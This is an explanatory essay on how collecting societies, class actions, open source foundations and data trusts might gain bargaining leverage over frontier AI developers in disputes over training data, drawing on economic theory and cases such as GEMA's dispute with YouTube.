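# Collective enforcement bodies and the power of AI developers: what collecting societies, class actions, open source foundations and data trusts can win for individuals

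## The problem and the four kinds of body

A collective enforcement body is an organisation or legal arrangement that gathers the claims, rights or data of many people and acts on them as one. French composers and publishers founded SACEM in 1851 to collect fees from the cafés and concert halls that played their music, because no composer could monitor every café in Paris alone. Trade unions do much the same for labour. In the 2020s, bodies of this sort entered a new dispute with companies that train artificial intelligence models on books, music, software code and records of what users do.

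The most powerful of those companies are the frontier developers, which train the most capable AI models of their time. Leverage over a developer is the ability to make it do something it would not otherwise do, because refusing would leave it worse off. A single writer, programmer or user almost never has such leverage.

### Why one person has little power

A novelist who believes that a developer copied her books to train a model has a right to sue, but the first obstacle is cost. A single copyright case can cost millions of dollars, according to *Copyright Is Supposed to Help Creators* (2025), an opinion piece on the intellectual property site IPWatchdog. That figure is rough, and simple cases cost far less, but a case against an AI company is not simple. The US Congress created a cheaper forum, the Copyright Claims Board, for claims of up to $30,000, but a defendant can decline to take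 part, which leaves the claimant with the federal courts.

Suppose her claim is worth exactly that $30,000 and a lawsuit costs $1 million. Unless the court makes the loser pay her lawyers, she ends up $970,000 worse off after winning. If 1,000 writers with identical claims share one lawsuit at the same price, each pays $1,000 and the sum at stake is $30 million. Group suits cost more than single ones and the lawyers take a cut, so this example slightly overstates the benefit of pooling, but pooling still makes the lawsuit worthwhile.

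Some individual claims are bigger than this. US courts can award "statutory damages" without proof of loss, usually between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work and up to $150,000 if the copying was wilful. An author with twenty novels might receive a substantial sum, but only if she registered the books with the Copyright Office in time. Many bloggers, photographers and programmers never register anything.

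The novelist then has to prove her case, but the evidence of which books a developer copied, where it got them and what it did with the copies is on the developer's own servers. Outsiders can sometimes find proof by prompting the finished model, because of memorisation, in which a model stores a training work so that simple prompts bring it back nearly unchanged. But a model can learn from a book without ever reproducing it. In that case the novelist depends on discovery, the stage before trial in which each side must hand over relevant documents, and she needs lawyers and technical experts to make sense of what she receives. The law firm Debevoise, quoted in Best Law Firms' *AI's War in the Courtroom*, suggested that high-profile plaintiffs were joining forces partly to manage the cost and complexity of discovery. A lone novelist would have even more reason to share that cost.

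She can't do much by withholding her next book either. If a training set holds ten trillion words and her novel has 100,000, the novel is one part in a hundred million. Its marginal value, meaning how much worse the model would be without it, is close to zero, even if a model trained on no novels at all would be much worse. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) describes how a company builds something valuable from billions of exchanges that each seem too small to negotiate over.

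A programmer who gives code away under a free licence loses no sale when an AI developer ignores the licence, so it is hard to put a price on the harm. Users have normally accepted the terms of service when they signed up, and their main way to protest is to leave.

### A few developers, a billion users

A large AI developer does not notice one user leaving. ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users by December 2026, up from 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). Its maker, OpenAI, counted more than two million businesses using its models in July, according to CTV News. Google's rival app, Gemini, passed a billion monthly users in August, by the company's own count (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026). The two apps' user counts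 can't simply be added together, because many people use both and a monthly count includes less frequent users than a weekly one.

The developers that collective bodies face are what Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* calls a "handful" of companies and labs. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, measures computing power in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had about 1.74 million units, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's Superintelligence Labs just under a million and SpaceXAI, the former xAI, 0.6 million. The ranges are wide (DeepMind's is 1 million to 2.5 million), so the order at the top is uncertain. The growth is much clearer, with OpenAI's capacity rising roughly 17-fold in two years. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion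 on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a claim for a few million dollars would be a tiny part of its budget.

The limited concentration of AI computing power affects how much any one deal or lawsuit can achieve. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used fewer than 4 million of the perhaps 16 million units in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimates for DeepMind and Meta brings the total to about 6.1 million, or under 40%. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of what they run on.

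No company has held the lead in AI for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one, for about a year from March 2023. The next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that every model at the front of the index since 2023 has come from the United States, with Chinese models an average of seven months behind. By its figures, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by about four months in early 2026. So a body that wins something from one developer still has to deal with that developer's rivals, some of them under other countries' laws, and with models that no company controls any longer.

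### The four bodies

A collecting society licenses many creators' rights together, collects the fees and shares them out. GEMA in Germany and ASCAP in the United States do this for music, and other societies act for authors or visual artists. Creators opt in by signing a contract that lets the society manage the rights in their works. Some countries, especially the Nordic ones, let a society's licence cover non-members too unless they object. The society can threaten to sue over a whole catalogue or refuse to license it, which is harder for a developer to ignore than a dispute over one song. But some laws limit refusal. German law, for instance, requires a society to license its rights on reasonable terms to anyone who asks, so much of the dispute is over price.

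In a class action, a few people sue on behalf of everyone harmed in the same way, and the result binds all who do not leave the class. US federal courts are the main venue. A judge must first certify that the claims are similar enough to try together. In a suit for damages, the class then includes everyone who fits its definition, even people who have never heard of the case. Damages add up across the class, so at the statutory rates above, a class covering 100,000 works puts $75 million at stake at the usual minimum and as much as $15 billion if the copying was wilful. Anthropic settled a class action over pirated books for $1.5 billion. A class has no office or permanent staff, and it dissolves when the case is over.

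An open source foundation, such as the Free Software Foundation or the Apache Software Foundation, is a non-profit that holds, governs or defends freely licensed software for its contributors and users. Contributors opt in by submitting code. Some sign their copyright over to the foundation, but many keep it. This matters because generally only the copyright owner or someone with an exclusive licence can sue for infringement. A foundation's main threat depends on copyleft, a licence condition that requires anyone who distributes the software to pass on its source code and the same freedoms. A company that breaks this condition loses its permission to distribute the software and infringes copyright if it continues. Many projects instead use "permissive" licences, which require little more than a credit and so give a foundation much less to enforce.

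In a data trust, trustees manage people's data, or their rights over it, with a legal duty to act for them. A data trust is one kind of data intermediary, which is any organisation that negotiates access to data on behalf of the people it comes from. People normally opt in, although a government could enrol a whole population. Prewitt (2025), in *Three Pathways to Distributed Power in the AI Economy*, imagines a public hospital system doing so with a country's medical records. A trust can put pressure on a developer by threatening to withhold data the developer wants. Prewitt grants that there are few major successful precedents, and argues that a trust has to bargain as a union does, sometimes against the wishes of individual members. That conflicts slightly with the idea of a trustee as each person's faithful agent.

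### Two sources of leverage

These threats draw on two things: a legal claim, and the power to withhold something the developer needs.

A legal claim's influence on a developer depends on the odds that a court will agree, the size of the likely award, the disruption a court order would cause, and whether the claimants can afford to continue until judgment. Such claims mostly concern past copying. A class action has only its legal claim to bargain with, and once the class settles or loses, it has no further works to withhold.

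Withholding applies to future use, and it can work without a judge if the developer can't get the same thing elsewhere. That condition is hard to meet. Anyone can buy and scan a published novel, so a novelist who wants to keep it out of a training set needs the law behind her. Unpublished hospital records are easier to withhold. Prewitt argues that AI developers in general can largely buy the computing power they need but can't always buy new data, though he thinks specialised data is unlikely to be critical to the best general models. Its value lies in particular fields. A data trust relies mostly on withholding and a foundation mostly on legal claims, while a collecting society tries to use both, suing over past copying and offering a licence for future copying.

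### The legal rules behind the claims

Copyright gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy, distribute, adapt or publicly perform it, and to allow others to do so. Training a model begins with making copies, which brings AI developers under copyright law. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts and ideas, so a developer may use the facts a history book reports. Whether it may copy the book to get those facts is a harder question, which depends on exceptions to the owner's rights.

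Fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission, has no fixed list of permitted acts. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Two reasonable judges can weigh them differently, so neither side can be sure of the result, and that uncertainty affects the price of every settlement.

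The European Union's 2019 copyright directive has a more specific rule. Its text and data mining exception allows automated copying for analysis by anyone with lawful access to the work, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right. For works online, the reservation should be machine-readable. Rightsholders cannot block copying under a separate exception for research organisations.

This is an opt-out rule, meaning that people or works are included unless someone removes them. Under an opt-in rule, they are included only if someone adds them. Most people do nothing in either case, so the default has a large effect on who is included, and whom it favours depends on the setting. In a class action, opt-out helps the claimants by making the class larger. In the EU exception, it helps the developer, who can use the works of everyone who has not objected.

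An injunction is a court order to do something or to stop doing it, and a company that disobeys one risks fines or worse. For a developer earning billions from a model, an order to withdraw it could hurt far more than damages. Since the Supreme Court's 2006 decision in *eBay v. MercExchange*, a US claimant who wins must still show, among other things, that money would not repair the harm to get an injunction, whereas German law gives a rightsholder a claim to one once there is infringement and a risk that it will recur. A court can make a company switch off an online service, but it can't call back open-weight models from everyone who has downloaded them.

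### Four things a body might win

News reports tend to describe any settlement or judgment as a win without specifying what kind. The simplest thing to win is money, and the useful figure is the amount that reaches the writers, programmers or users after lawyers and administrators take their share. The number of eligible people who claim also matters.

A body can also win information that outsiders did not have about what a developer trained on or how a system behaves. Courts often let only the lawyers and their experts see such material, so a body that obtains it in a lawsuit may be unable to share it with its members.

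A change in conduct means that the developer does something differently, such as deleting a dataset or blocking certain outputs. A court order or settlement term that requires such a change is a conduct remedy. A licence fee alone is not a change in conduct, because the developer can pay it and train exactly as before.

The last is a say in what is built, meaning ongoing influence over future decisions, such as a veto on some uses of the data or a binding right to consultation before training starts. An order to delete one pirated library is a change in conduct rather than a say, because it gives no one the right to approve the next library. Vincent and colleagues want intermediaries to negotiate over compensation, reporting requirements and limits on downstream uses, which would cover all four if developers agreed.

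### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can show when pooling should produce leverage and which assumptions that requires, but not whether those assumptions hold for AI developers. Natural experiments are real events that resemble an experiment, such as a licensing dispute that takes a catalogue off a platform. They involve actual losses to companies, but their lessons are hard to apply to AI developers because a streaming service that loses a song can no longer play it, while a model already trained on the song keeps whatever it learned.

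A test case settles, at best, what one country's law requires on one set of facts, and an appeal can undo it. It doesn't show whether creators will be paid. Payment records show that to the dollar, but not whether the defendant behaves any better afterwards. The evidence on behavior comes from case reports of orders that changed how a system is run. A handful of these can establish that courts are able to change how a working system is run, but not how often they do, because people write up the orders that had an effect and forget the rest.

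Open source foundations have enforcement records going back decades, which makes them useful evidence of whether a small non-profit can keep up pressure year after year. Much of that record concerns companies that shipped copies of software inside devices, whereas a developer that offers its model only over the internet may never give anyone a copy.

Experiments with data isolate cause and effect best. Researchers remove or alter part of a training set and measure the damage to the model. However, they usually work with models far smaller than frontier ones, and they assume a level of participation that a real campaign would have to organise. Pilot projects test whether people will join a data trust and whether trustees can run it, but a pilot with only friendly partners can't show what would happen if a developer refused to cooperate.

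## Theory: when pooling claims should create bargaining power

In 1952 the Harvard economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that a powerful company tends to give rise to an organised opponent. Earlier economists had expected competition to protect buyers and workers, because a mill that overcharged would lose its customers to another mill. But by 1952 three or four giant firms dominated many American industries and seldom undercut each other. Galbraith thought that customers and suppliers now did much to restrain these firms, and he called this "countervailing power". His clearest example, in the chapter he later reprinted in *The Essential Galbraith* (2001), is the steel industry. Into the early 1920s its workers had twelve-hour days and 72-hour weeks, with a 24-hour shift every fortnight when the shifts changed. No single steelworker could do much about these hours, so the workers had a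 reason to form a union, which could also win them a share of the gains from the companies' market power.

Galbraith thought that a powerful firm's profits mattered as much as workers' hardship in leading them to organise against it. American farm workers had no significant union, he argued, because the ordinary farmer had no excess profit to share. Organisers kept trying in California, where large farms had real power over their workers. On this reasoning, frontier developers should attract much more organised opposition if they earn large profits than if competition erodes those profits.

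Galbraith also recognised that people need some capacity to organise and that buyers lose their power when demand is strong. A users' association that threatens to cancel its members' subscriptions won't worry a developer that already has more customers than its computers can serve. Strong demand helps the people who supply training data, though. In 2001, he admitted that he had carried the idea "somewhat to the extreme".

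### Why large groups often fail to organise

The economist Mancur Olson argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that people in a large group usually won't act on a common interest, even if every member is rational and wants the same result. Galbraith, like many others, had assumed that a common interest was enough to make people act.

Suppose a campaign would win $600 for each of a million writers, whether or not they paid its $50 membership fee. If it succeeds, a writer who paid is $550 better off and one who didn't is $600 better off. One writer's $50 has almost no effect on whether the campaign succeeds, so each writer has a reason not to pay. Because of this free-rider problem, the campaign raises very little money.

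Olson allowed that a small group may act voluntarily, though it usually does less than would be best for its members, and the largest members tend to bear more than their share of the cost. He argued that a large group needs either coercion or a separate reward that only contributors receive. He concluded that most unions could not survive without some form of compulsory membership.

A class action's opt-out rule avoids the free-rider problem by including people by default, and the lawyers usually advance the costs in return for a share of any money won. A collecting society normally pays royalties only to its members, which gives composers a reason to join. An open source foundation can survive on a few companies or enthusiasts who care enough about the software to pay for everyone. A data trust is in the weakest position if it asks thousands of people to sign up for a benefit that non-members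 will also enjoy. Olson said that his theory was not particularly useful for philanthropic and religious groups, and some free software volunteers resemble those groups more than a trade union.

### Why industries build collecting societies

SACEM shows that large groups of creators can organise. The usual explanation is transaction costs, meaning the cost of finding the other side, agreeing terms and checking compliance. If 1,000 songwriters each deal with five broadcasters, they need 5,000 contracts, but if they join one society, they need 1,000 membership agreements and five licences. *Compensating Creators of Intellectual Property* (Besen and Kirby, 1989) adds the cost of enforcement, which owners can share just as writers can share the cost of a lawsuit.

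Merges (1996), in *Contracting into liability rules*, used this to argue against compulsory licences. These are a form of liability rule, which lets anyone use a work if they pay a price set by a court or legislature, whereas a property rule requires the owner's permission. Many scholars in the 1990s wanted Congress to create more compulsory licences because asking every owner for permission was too expensive. Merges replied that "repeat players", the people and firms that trade rights repeatedly, will build their own institutions to cut this cost, provided the law gives them strong rights to begin with. His examples were ASCAP and BMI in American music, and the patent pools of car and aircraft makers.

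A society's standard licence then works like a private compulsory licence, because anyone who pays can have it. *The Winding Stream* (Holland, 2010), a law journal note on internet radio, explains that Merges preferred the private kind because the two sides renegotiate it repeatedly, which keeps the price closer to what the rights are worth. A price set by statute acts as a ceiling, because nobody will offer more than the rate at which they may copy anyway. A review on the legal site Jotwell credits the law professor Mark Lemley with showing that parties can also bargain around a bad compulsory licence. That weakens Merges's case for strong property rights, but not his point that people often find ways to make dealing with each other cheaper.

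AI training fits part of this theory. Developers are repeat players because they train new models all the time, while a blogger is not. The larger difficulty is that Merges starts from a right to refuse. If a court decides that training on lawfully bought books is fair use, authors have no right to refuse that copying, and a collecting society can't pool a right its members don't have.

Even where the right exists, joining a society changes it. In *The Necessity to collectivize copyright*, Schovsbo describes a basic shift in copyright from property rules, which let owners refuse a use, towards liability rules, which entitle them only to payment. This suits a composer who wants royalties, but a novelist who joined hoping to keep her books out of AI models might find that the society had licensed them.

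*Is Collective Administration of Copyrights Justified by the Economic Literature?* is more doubtful about the savings. It argues that people usually assume them, that less restrictive arrangements could often achieve them, and that digital technology keeps lowering the cost of dealing one to one. This seems right, but even if software could find every owner and agree a price within seconds, the owner of one minor novel would still have little to bargain with.

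### Why one person's data sells for almost nothing

A person who refuses to share personal data can still lose privacy, because other people's data reveals much of the same information. Economists call this a data externality. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) illustrates it with one platform and two users. The platform values what it can learn about each user at 1. The first user values her privacy at one-half, and the second values his at *v*. The two are so alike that data about one predicts the other almost perfectly.

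The first user sells her data because the platform will pay more than her privacy is worth to her. Her data also reveals nearly everything about the second user, so he has little privacy left to protect and will sell his own data for close to nothing. But his data reveals hers too, so she can't charge much either, and the platform gets both sets of data for almost nothing.

If *v* is below 1, the only harm is that the platform keeps nearly all the gain. If *v* is 3, however, the platform gains 2 in total and the users lose privacy worth 3.5, so the three together are 1.5 worse off. If the users bargained together, they would refuse anything below 3.5, and the platform would not buy. This works only if the agreement binds the first user, who would otherwise sell.

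In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, competition between platforms does not raise these low prices and may leave people worse off overall. As a remedy, they propose a mediator rather than a union. The mediator would transform each person's data before sharing it, removing what would reveal information about others.

Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study an intermediary that buys data from consumers and sells it to a producer, who uses it to set prices. The intermediary has to pay each consumer only for what her data adds to everyone else's, and that addition shrinks as more consumers sell their data. If all consumers have the same taste for a product and half the variation in each person's data is noise, the paper's formulas imply that an intermediary with ten consumers can charge the producer about 2.3, in the model's units, and pays the consumers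 about 0.03 in total. With 1,000 consumers, it can charge about 250 and pays about 0.0004 in total.

Both models concern companies that predict what customers will do, so they apply to training data only where one source can replace another. Ten newspaper reports of the same election result give an AI model much the same facts, but a doctor's notes on a rare disease are harder to replace.

*Data Unions*, a note in the *California Law Review*, proposes democratically elected organisations that would pool users' data and bargain with platforms. It draws on the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argued that the value of data comes from what it reveals about groups of similar people. One of its examples is Crisis Text Line, a mental health support line that used its conversations with texters to market customer service software. A single texter who withheld consent would have made little difference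 to that product. The proposed unions would negotiate over how companies use data and what they build with it. They would not seek payment, on the grounds that paying people might encourage them to give up even more data. Without payments, however, a union lacks the most obvious separate reward for joining.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer trains a model on a million equally useful works. Suppose also that a model trained on *n* works is worth $100 million × log₁₀(*n*), so every tenfold increase in works adds $100 million. Then 1,000 works make a model worth $300 million, 100,000 works make one worth $500 million, and the full million makes one worth $600 million. These figures are invented, and the experiments that measure real losses come later, but the shape is reasonable because extra data usually helps less and less.

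A group can demand at most what the developer would lose if the group withdrew. Two equally patient bargainers might split that sum, so half of it is a better guess at the actual price.

| Who withdraws | Developer's loss | Loss per work withdrawn | Loss if the developer also has 100,000 free substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One work | $43 | $43 | $39 |
| A tenth of the works | $4.6 million | $46 | $4.1 million |
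| Nine-tenths of the works | $100 million | $111 | $74 million |
| All of the works | $600 million | $600 | $104 million |

A single writer could demand at most $43, which would not pay for an hour of a lawyer's time, so in practice she gets nothing. A tenth of the writers could together demand up to $4.6 million. That is enough to hire lawyers, but each writer's share is only about $2 more than she could demand alone. At this size, pooling helps almost entirely by letting members share the costs. All million writers together could demand up to $600 million.

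Suppose ten rival societies each control a tenth of the works and negotiate separately, each assuming that the other nine will reach a deal. They could demand about $46 million in total. A single society controlling all the works could demand thirteen times as much.

*Countervailing Power* (Snyder, 2008) describes the same effect from the buyer's side. When extra quantities add less and less to the total gain from trade, a large buyer gets a better price per unit than a small one. In a laboratory study that Snyder co-authored, large buyers got discounts only when the total gain grew in this way, as the theory implies. Studies of medicines and hospital services found such discounts only where several suppliers competed. If the same holds in reverse, a pool of works should do better when several developers want it than when only one does.

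Suppose the developer can also use 100,000 equally useful works for free, perhaps old books whose copyright has expired. If all the writers withdraw, the model is still worth $500 million, so the most they can demand drops from $600 million to $104 million. The lone writer's figure falls only from $43 to $39. Substitutes weaken the biggest pools most, because much of their bargaining power came from the threat of leaving the developer with nothing.

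Writers who stay out of the pool have nearly the same effect as old books. If 900,000 writers join and withhold their works, the developer still has the works of the other 100,000, so it loses $100 million. The last tenth of the writers therefore accounts for five-sixths of the pool's possible leverage. Staying out is also more profitable during a boycott, because with so few works left, each extra one is worth about $434 to the developer. The free-rider problem is therefore worst when the pool most needs everyone to join.

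The logarithm exaggerates this somewhat, since real works differ in quality and no developer will ever face a boycott by every writer. But it suggests that pooling has the best chance where one body can represent nearly all of the relevant data. A body for recorded speech in a small language could come much closer to this than a society of English-language novelists.

### A proposal for collective bargaining over information

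Vincent and colleagues want to create pools like this deliberately. They point out that information costs almost nothing to copy, so competition pushes its price towards zero. Creators have earned money partly through copyright and secrecy, and partly because extracting anything valuable from scattered sources was hard work. AI makes that work much easier for everyone. In their view, the profit then goes to whoever has the most money to act on what they learn, and at the extreme a "capital singularity" leaves financial and market power with very few companies, or just one.

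One proposal is for producers of information, such as journalists and researchers, to form joint ventures across whole industries. Communities and consumers would do the same with the data they generate. Trusted representatives would hold the information privately and release it to developers on negotiated terms. Members would also try to stop developers from getting the same material without asking.

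The terms could limit downstream use, meaning what a developer may do with a model after training it. For example, a group of hospitals might license its records for diagnosis but forbid their use in setting insurance premiums. In the worked example, a developer would accept a limit only if the limit and the fee together cost it less than going without the data, so a pool that can demand $4.6 million would not persuade a developer to give up a $50 million line of business.

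Compliance is also hard to check, because nobody can easily see which records influenced a particular answer. Vincent and colleagues therefore call for better tools to track where data came from and estimate its value. Another problem is that a contract normally binds only the company that signs it. If that company publishes the model's weights, the people who download them have made no promise to the hospitals.

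Collective bargaining over licences depends on antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors to fix prices together. Thousands of freelance writers who agree not to license their work below a certain fee may look like a cartel under that law. Vincent and colleagues suggest that this may be the most basic obstacle, because people who fear prosecution won't organise. They want agencies such as the US Federal Trade Commission and Department of Justice to issue "safe harbours", rules stating that such bargaining ventures do not break the law. They add that US states might be able to help through Parker immunity, a doctrine that shields some conduct from federal antitrust law when a state authorises it.

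Vincent and colleagues argue against relying on regulation alone because AI companies have too much political influence, regulation is slow and patchy, and countries struggle to coordinate. They also doubt that rules alone would give people a reason to keep producing new information, which is their best point. Their point about political influence is weaker, because a company that can block a regulation can presumably block a safe harbour too. Still, a contract can apply wherever the developer operates, without a treaty.

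Others would rather spread power by making models open. Vincent and colleagues reply that this fails if the best closed models stay ahead, or if only rich companies can afford to profit from open ones. Open-weight models are only about four months behind, so the first objection is weaker than it may have seemed in 2025. The second is stronger, because running a model for millions of people takes a great deal of computing power, whoever trained it.

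### Would licensing entrench the richest developers?

A pool with real leverage could charge a price that only a few developers can pay. A fee of $104 million is about 1% of Anthropic's estimated quarterly spending on computing and infrastructure, but a start-up with $50 million in the bank could not pay it. The leading companies also trained earlier models on material they never licensed, so newcomers would face a cost that their rivals had partly avoided.

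Something like this nearly happened to internet radio. In 2007, as Holland recounts, the US Copyright Royalty Board set fees for each performance of a recording that industry commentators said would "wipe out an entire class of business", namely small independent stations. Early analysis suggested that even Pandora, one of the largest services, could not stay profitable. Two years later SoundExchange, which administers the rights, agreed on different rates through 2015 with a group of large and small webcasters. SoundExchange had good reason to compromise, because a station that closes pays nothing. A pool of writers would have the same reason to charge small developers less, perhaps by asking for a share of revenue.

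This reply is weaker if the leading developer offers to pay extra for an exclusive licence. It gains from keeping rivals away from the data, possibly by more than all the smaller developers could pay together. A duty to license anyone who asks, like Germany's, would prevent such deals, but it would also take away the pool's power to refuse a licence.

Vincent and colleagues suggest another approach, in which intermediaries put data into a commons that anyone except market leaders may use. They compare the cut-off to the EU's definition of very large platforms. This might help small developers a lot, although a leader could still learn from the data indirectly by training on the outputs of a smaller rival's model. Vincent and colleagues also argue that giving everyone free access would not fix concentration, because the companies with the most capital benefit most from public information.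 That is plausible, but a badly priced licence could still make concentration worse.

### Would the pool become a monopoly?

The single society in the worked example has leverage because it is the only seller. Priest (2021), in *The Future of Music Copyright Collectives in the Digital Streaming Age*, calls monopoly pricing the major long-standing concern about collective licensing, especially when a society sells blanket licences covering its whole catalogue. A developer might pass the cost on to users. Snyder describes models in which a retailer's countervailing power raises the prices shoppers pay. The economist George Stigler complained in 1954 that Galbraith had not explained why two powerful sides would remove monopoly profits rather than share them. Vincent and colleagues concede in a footnote that collective action could create unhealthy "labor cartel" conditions.

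Supervising the single society's prices preserves more of creators' leverage than splitting it into competing societies, which in the example cuts the maximum they can demand from $600 million to about $46 million. Courts and regulators already supervise some music societies' prices.

One body can also be cheaper for the developer than several when the rights the developer needs, unlike the works in the example, can't replace one another. A developer that wants to use a translated novel may need permission from both the author and the translator, and each can hold out for nearly the whole value of the book. A society that represents both would ask for one price.

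A monopoly can also neglect its own members. Olson noted that some organisations serve only their leaders, though he expected most of those that do nothing for their members to perish. *Data Unions* proposes that members elect the organisation that bargains for them. But elections have a free-rider problem too, and a member with a few hundred dollars at stake has little reason to read the accounts before voting.

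## Natural experiments: disputes between collective bodies and platforms

GEMA, the German music society, gives its best-paid members the most say. Songwriters whose royalties stay above a set level for several years can become "ordinary" members, who vote at the general assembly, while everyone else elects a few dozen delegates. Around 2010, about one member in twenty had ordinary status, and this group received just over 60% of what GEMA paid its members. One advantage of the system is that it gives votes to people with a reason to read the accounts. But a songwriter who earns €80 a year has almost no influence over the terms GEMA agrees with a company like YouTube.

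### How a collecting society works

A creator joins by giving the society a mandate, a contract that sets out which rights the society will manage. GEMA normally takes these rights exclusively, so a radio station can't bypass it and buy a cheaper licence from the songwriter. ASCAP can take only non-exclusive rights, so its members can also make their own deals. In the European Union, a 2014 directive lets members withdraw whole categories of rights with no more than six months' notice, so a big music publisher can move its online rights elsewhere and leave the rest with the society.

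Some mandates pass through several organisations. Four other societies own Britain's Copyright Licensing Agency (CLA), which sells licences for copying from books and magazines. One of them acts for about 130,000 authors and another for more than 4,500 publishers, as the CLA's general counsel, Serena Dederding, said in the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2025). A school or company buys one licence, the CLA passes the money to the four societies, and they pay their members.

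When a new use such as AI training comes along, it may be unclear whether an old mandate covers it. In late 2025 the CLA was planning an AI licence for text that would include only the works of people who opted in. Ed Newton-Rex, who runs the campaign group Fairly Trained, told the same committee that when he ran an opt-out scheme at an AI company, fewer than 10% of the people who could leave did so. He thought many had missed the email or not understood it. A society that extended every mandate by default would probably have a much larger catalogue to license and many members who had never really agreed.

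The society then publishes tariffs, its standard prices. A streaming service might pay a percentage of its revenue with a minimum for each play, while a bar pays according to its size. Suppose a German radio station's fees include €100 for one song. GEMA deducts about €15 for running costs (ASCAP reports costs nearer 10%). A tenth of the rest goes to social and cultural purposes, such as support for older members, which leaves €76.50. Under GEMA's usual split for broadcasts, the composer then gets about €32, the lyricist €19 and the publisher €25.50.

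The society also has to work out which songs earned the money. A streaming service can report every play, but a bar reports nothing, so societies divide the bar's fee using samples or radio playlists. These methods favour music that is already popular.

Creators and publishers also fight over how to divide the money that collecting societies bring in. VG Wort, the German society for authors, for decades paid publishers up to half of some of the money it collected. An author, Martin Vogel, sued, and in 2016 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that VG Wort had no right to do this, because the law gave the money to authors. In 2021 parliament allowed publishers a share again but guaranteed authors at least two-thirds. Any society that licenses books to AI developers will also have to settle how to divide the money between authors and publishers.

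### Societies that can't refuse

The German duty to license on reasonable terms dates from 1965. If the two sides can't agree on a price, the law lets the user go ahead once it has paid the part of the fee it accepts and put the rest into escrow. An arbitration board at the German patent office reviews the tariff, and after that the case can go to court in Munich.

The American rules came out of antitrust cases that the US Department of Justice brought against ASCAP and BMI. Since 1941 both societies have operated under consent decrees, settlements that a court can enforce. The decrees require them to license anyone who applies and to treat similar customers alike. An applicant can start playing the music straight away, and if the parties can't agree on a fee, a federal judge in New York sets one.

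Some large music publishers tried to get round this in the early 2010s. They wanted ASCAP to keep licensing their songs to radio stations and bars, while they withdrew their digital rights and negotiated with the internet radio service Pandora themselves. In 2013 the judge ruled that a publisher had to be wholly in ASCAP or wholly out. The next year she set Pandora's rate at 1.85% of revenue, although ASCAP had asked for a rate rising to 3%. An appeals court upheld both rulings in 2015.

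So a society under these rules can set a price, or at least propose one, but often it can't refuse a licence. In the worked example with a million writers, a pool's leverage came from what the developer would lose in a boycott. Without a boycott, the society is left arguing before a judge about a fair price. This still helps composers, since most bars and broadcasters would rather pay than argue. The society can also sue anyone who uses its music without applying for a licence.

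### GEMA and YouTube, 2009 to 2016

YouTube's first licence from GEMA ran out at the end of March 2009. GEMA wanted a fixed sum for every view, and YouTube wanted to pay a share of its advertising revenue. Without a deal, YouTube blocked most professional music videos in Germany, and people who clicked on one saw a notice that named GEMA as the reason. GEMA sued over the wording, and a Munich court ruled in 2014 that it was misleading.

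YouTube could have put the disputed money into escrow and kept the videos up. YouTube, not the society, took the music away, presumably because it expected losing German music videos to cost less than accepting a price per view that other countries' societies might then ask for.

GEMA also sued YouTube. In 2012 a Hamburg court ruled that YouTube had to keep seven of twelve disputed songs off the site, a partial victory that brought GEMA no money and left even fewer videos available. In Munich GEMA claimed about €1.6 million for 1,000 songs, at 0.375 euro cents a view. It lost there in 2015 and again on appeal in January 2016, because the judges held that users, not YouTube, were responsible for the uploads. In November 2016 the two sides announced a licence that also covered the years since 2009, but they kept the price secret.

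In *Video Killed the Radio Star?* (2020), Tobias Kretschmer and Christian Peukert measured how the block affected music sales. They used two sudden changes in Germany: the block in 2009 and the arrival in 2013 of Vevo, a music video service licensed by GEMA. Losing the videos cut recorded music sales by about 5% to 10% on average, and getting videos back raised them by a similar amount. New artists gained the most from online video. The standoff therefore cost musicians money, including GEMA's members, who earn royalties on each recording sold. The study can't show whether those members gained overall, because that depends on the secret price.

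YouTube may have agreed to the 2016 licence because it expected copyright law to become less favourable to it. In September 2016, two months before the deal, the European Commission had proposed a copyright directive that would make video platforms more responsible for what their users upload. If that is why YouTube settled, GEMA's leverage came largely from the proposed directive rather than from its seven years of holding out.

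SESAC, a small US society, had a shorter dispute with YouTube. It is not under a consent decree and can refuse a licence. When their agreement ran out in September 2024, YouTube blocked songs by Adele, Bob Dylan and others, and the companies reached a new deal within days. This is only one case, and the terms are again secret. SESAC's catalogue is also much smaller than GEMA's, so a deal was cheaper for YouTube.

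### Google and the publishers of Germany and Spain, 2014

In August 2013 Germany gave press publishers a new right to charge search engines and news aggregators for showing extracts from their articles. VG Media, a collecting society that represented Axel Springer and many other publishers, asked for up to 11% of the relevant revenue. Google refused to pay anything. In October 2014 it announced that it would show only headlines and links for VG Media's publishers, without the usual short extracts ("snippets") and small pictures.

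The publishers gave Google a free licence before the end of the month. Springer held out for about two more weeks with four of its titles, including the newspaper *Die Welt*. It then granted a free licence for those too, reporting that visits from Google's search results had fallen by almost 40% and visits from Google News by almost 80%.

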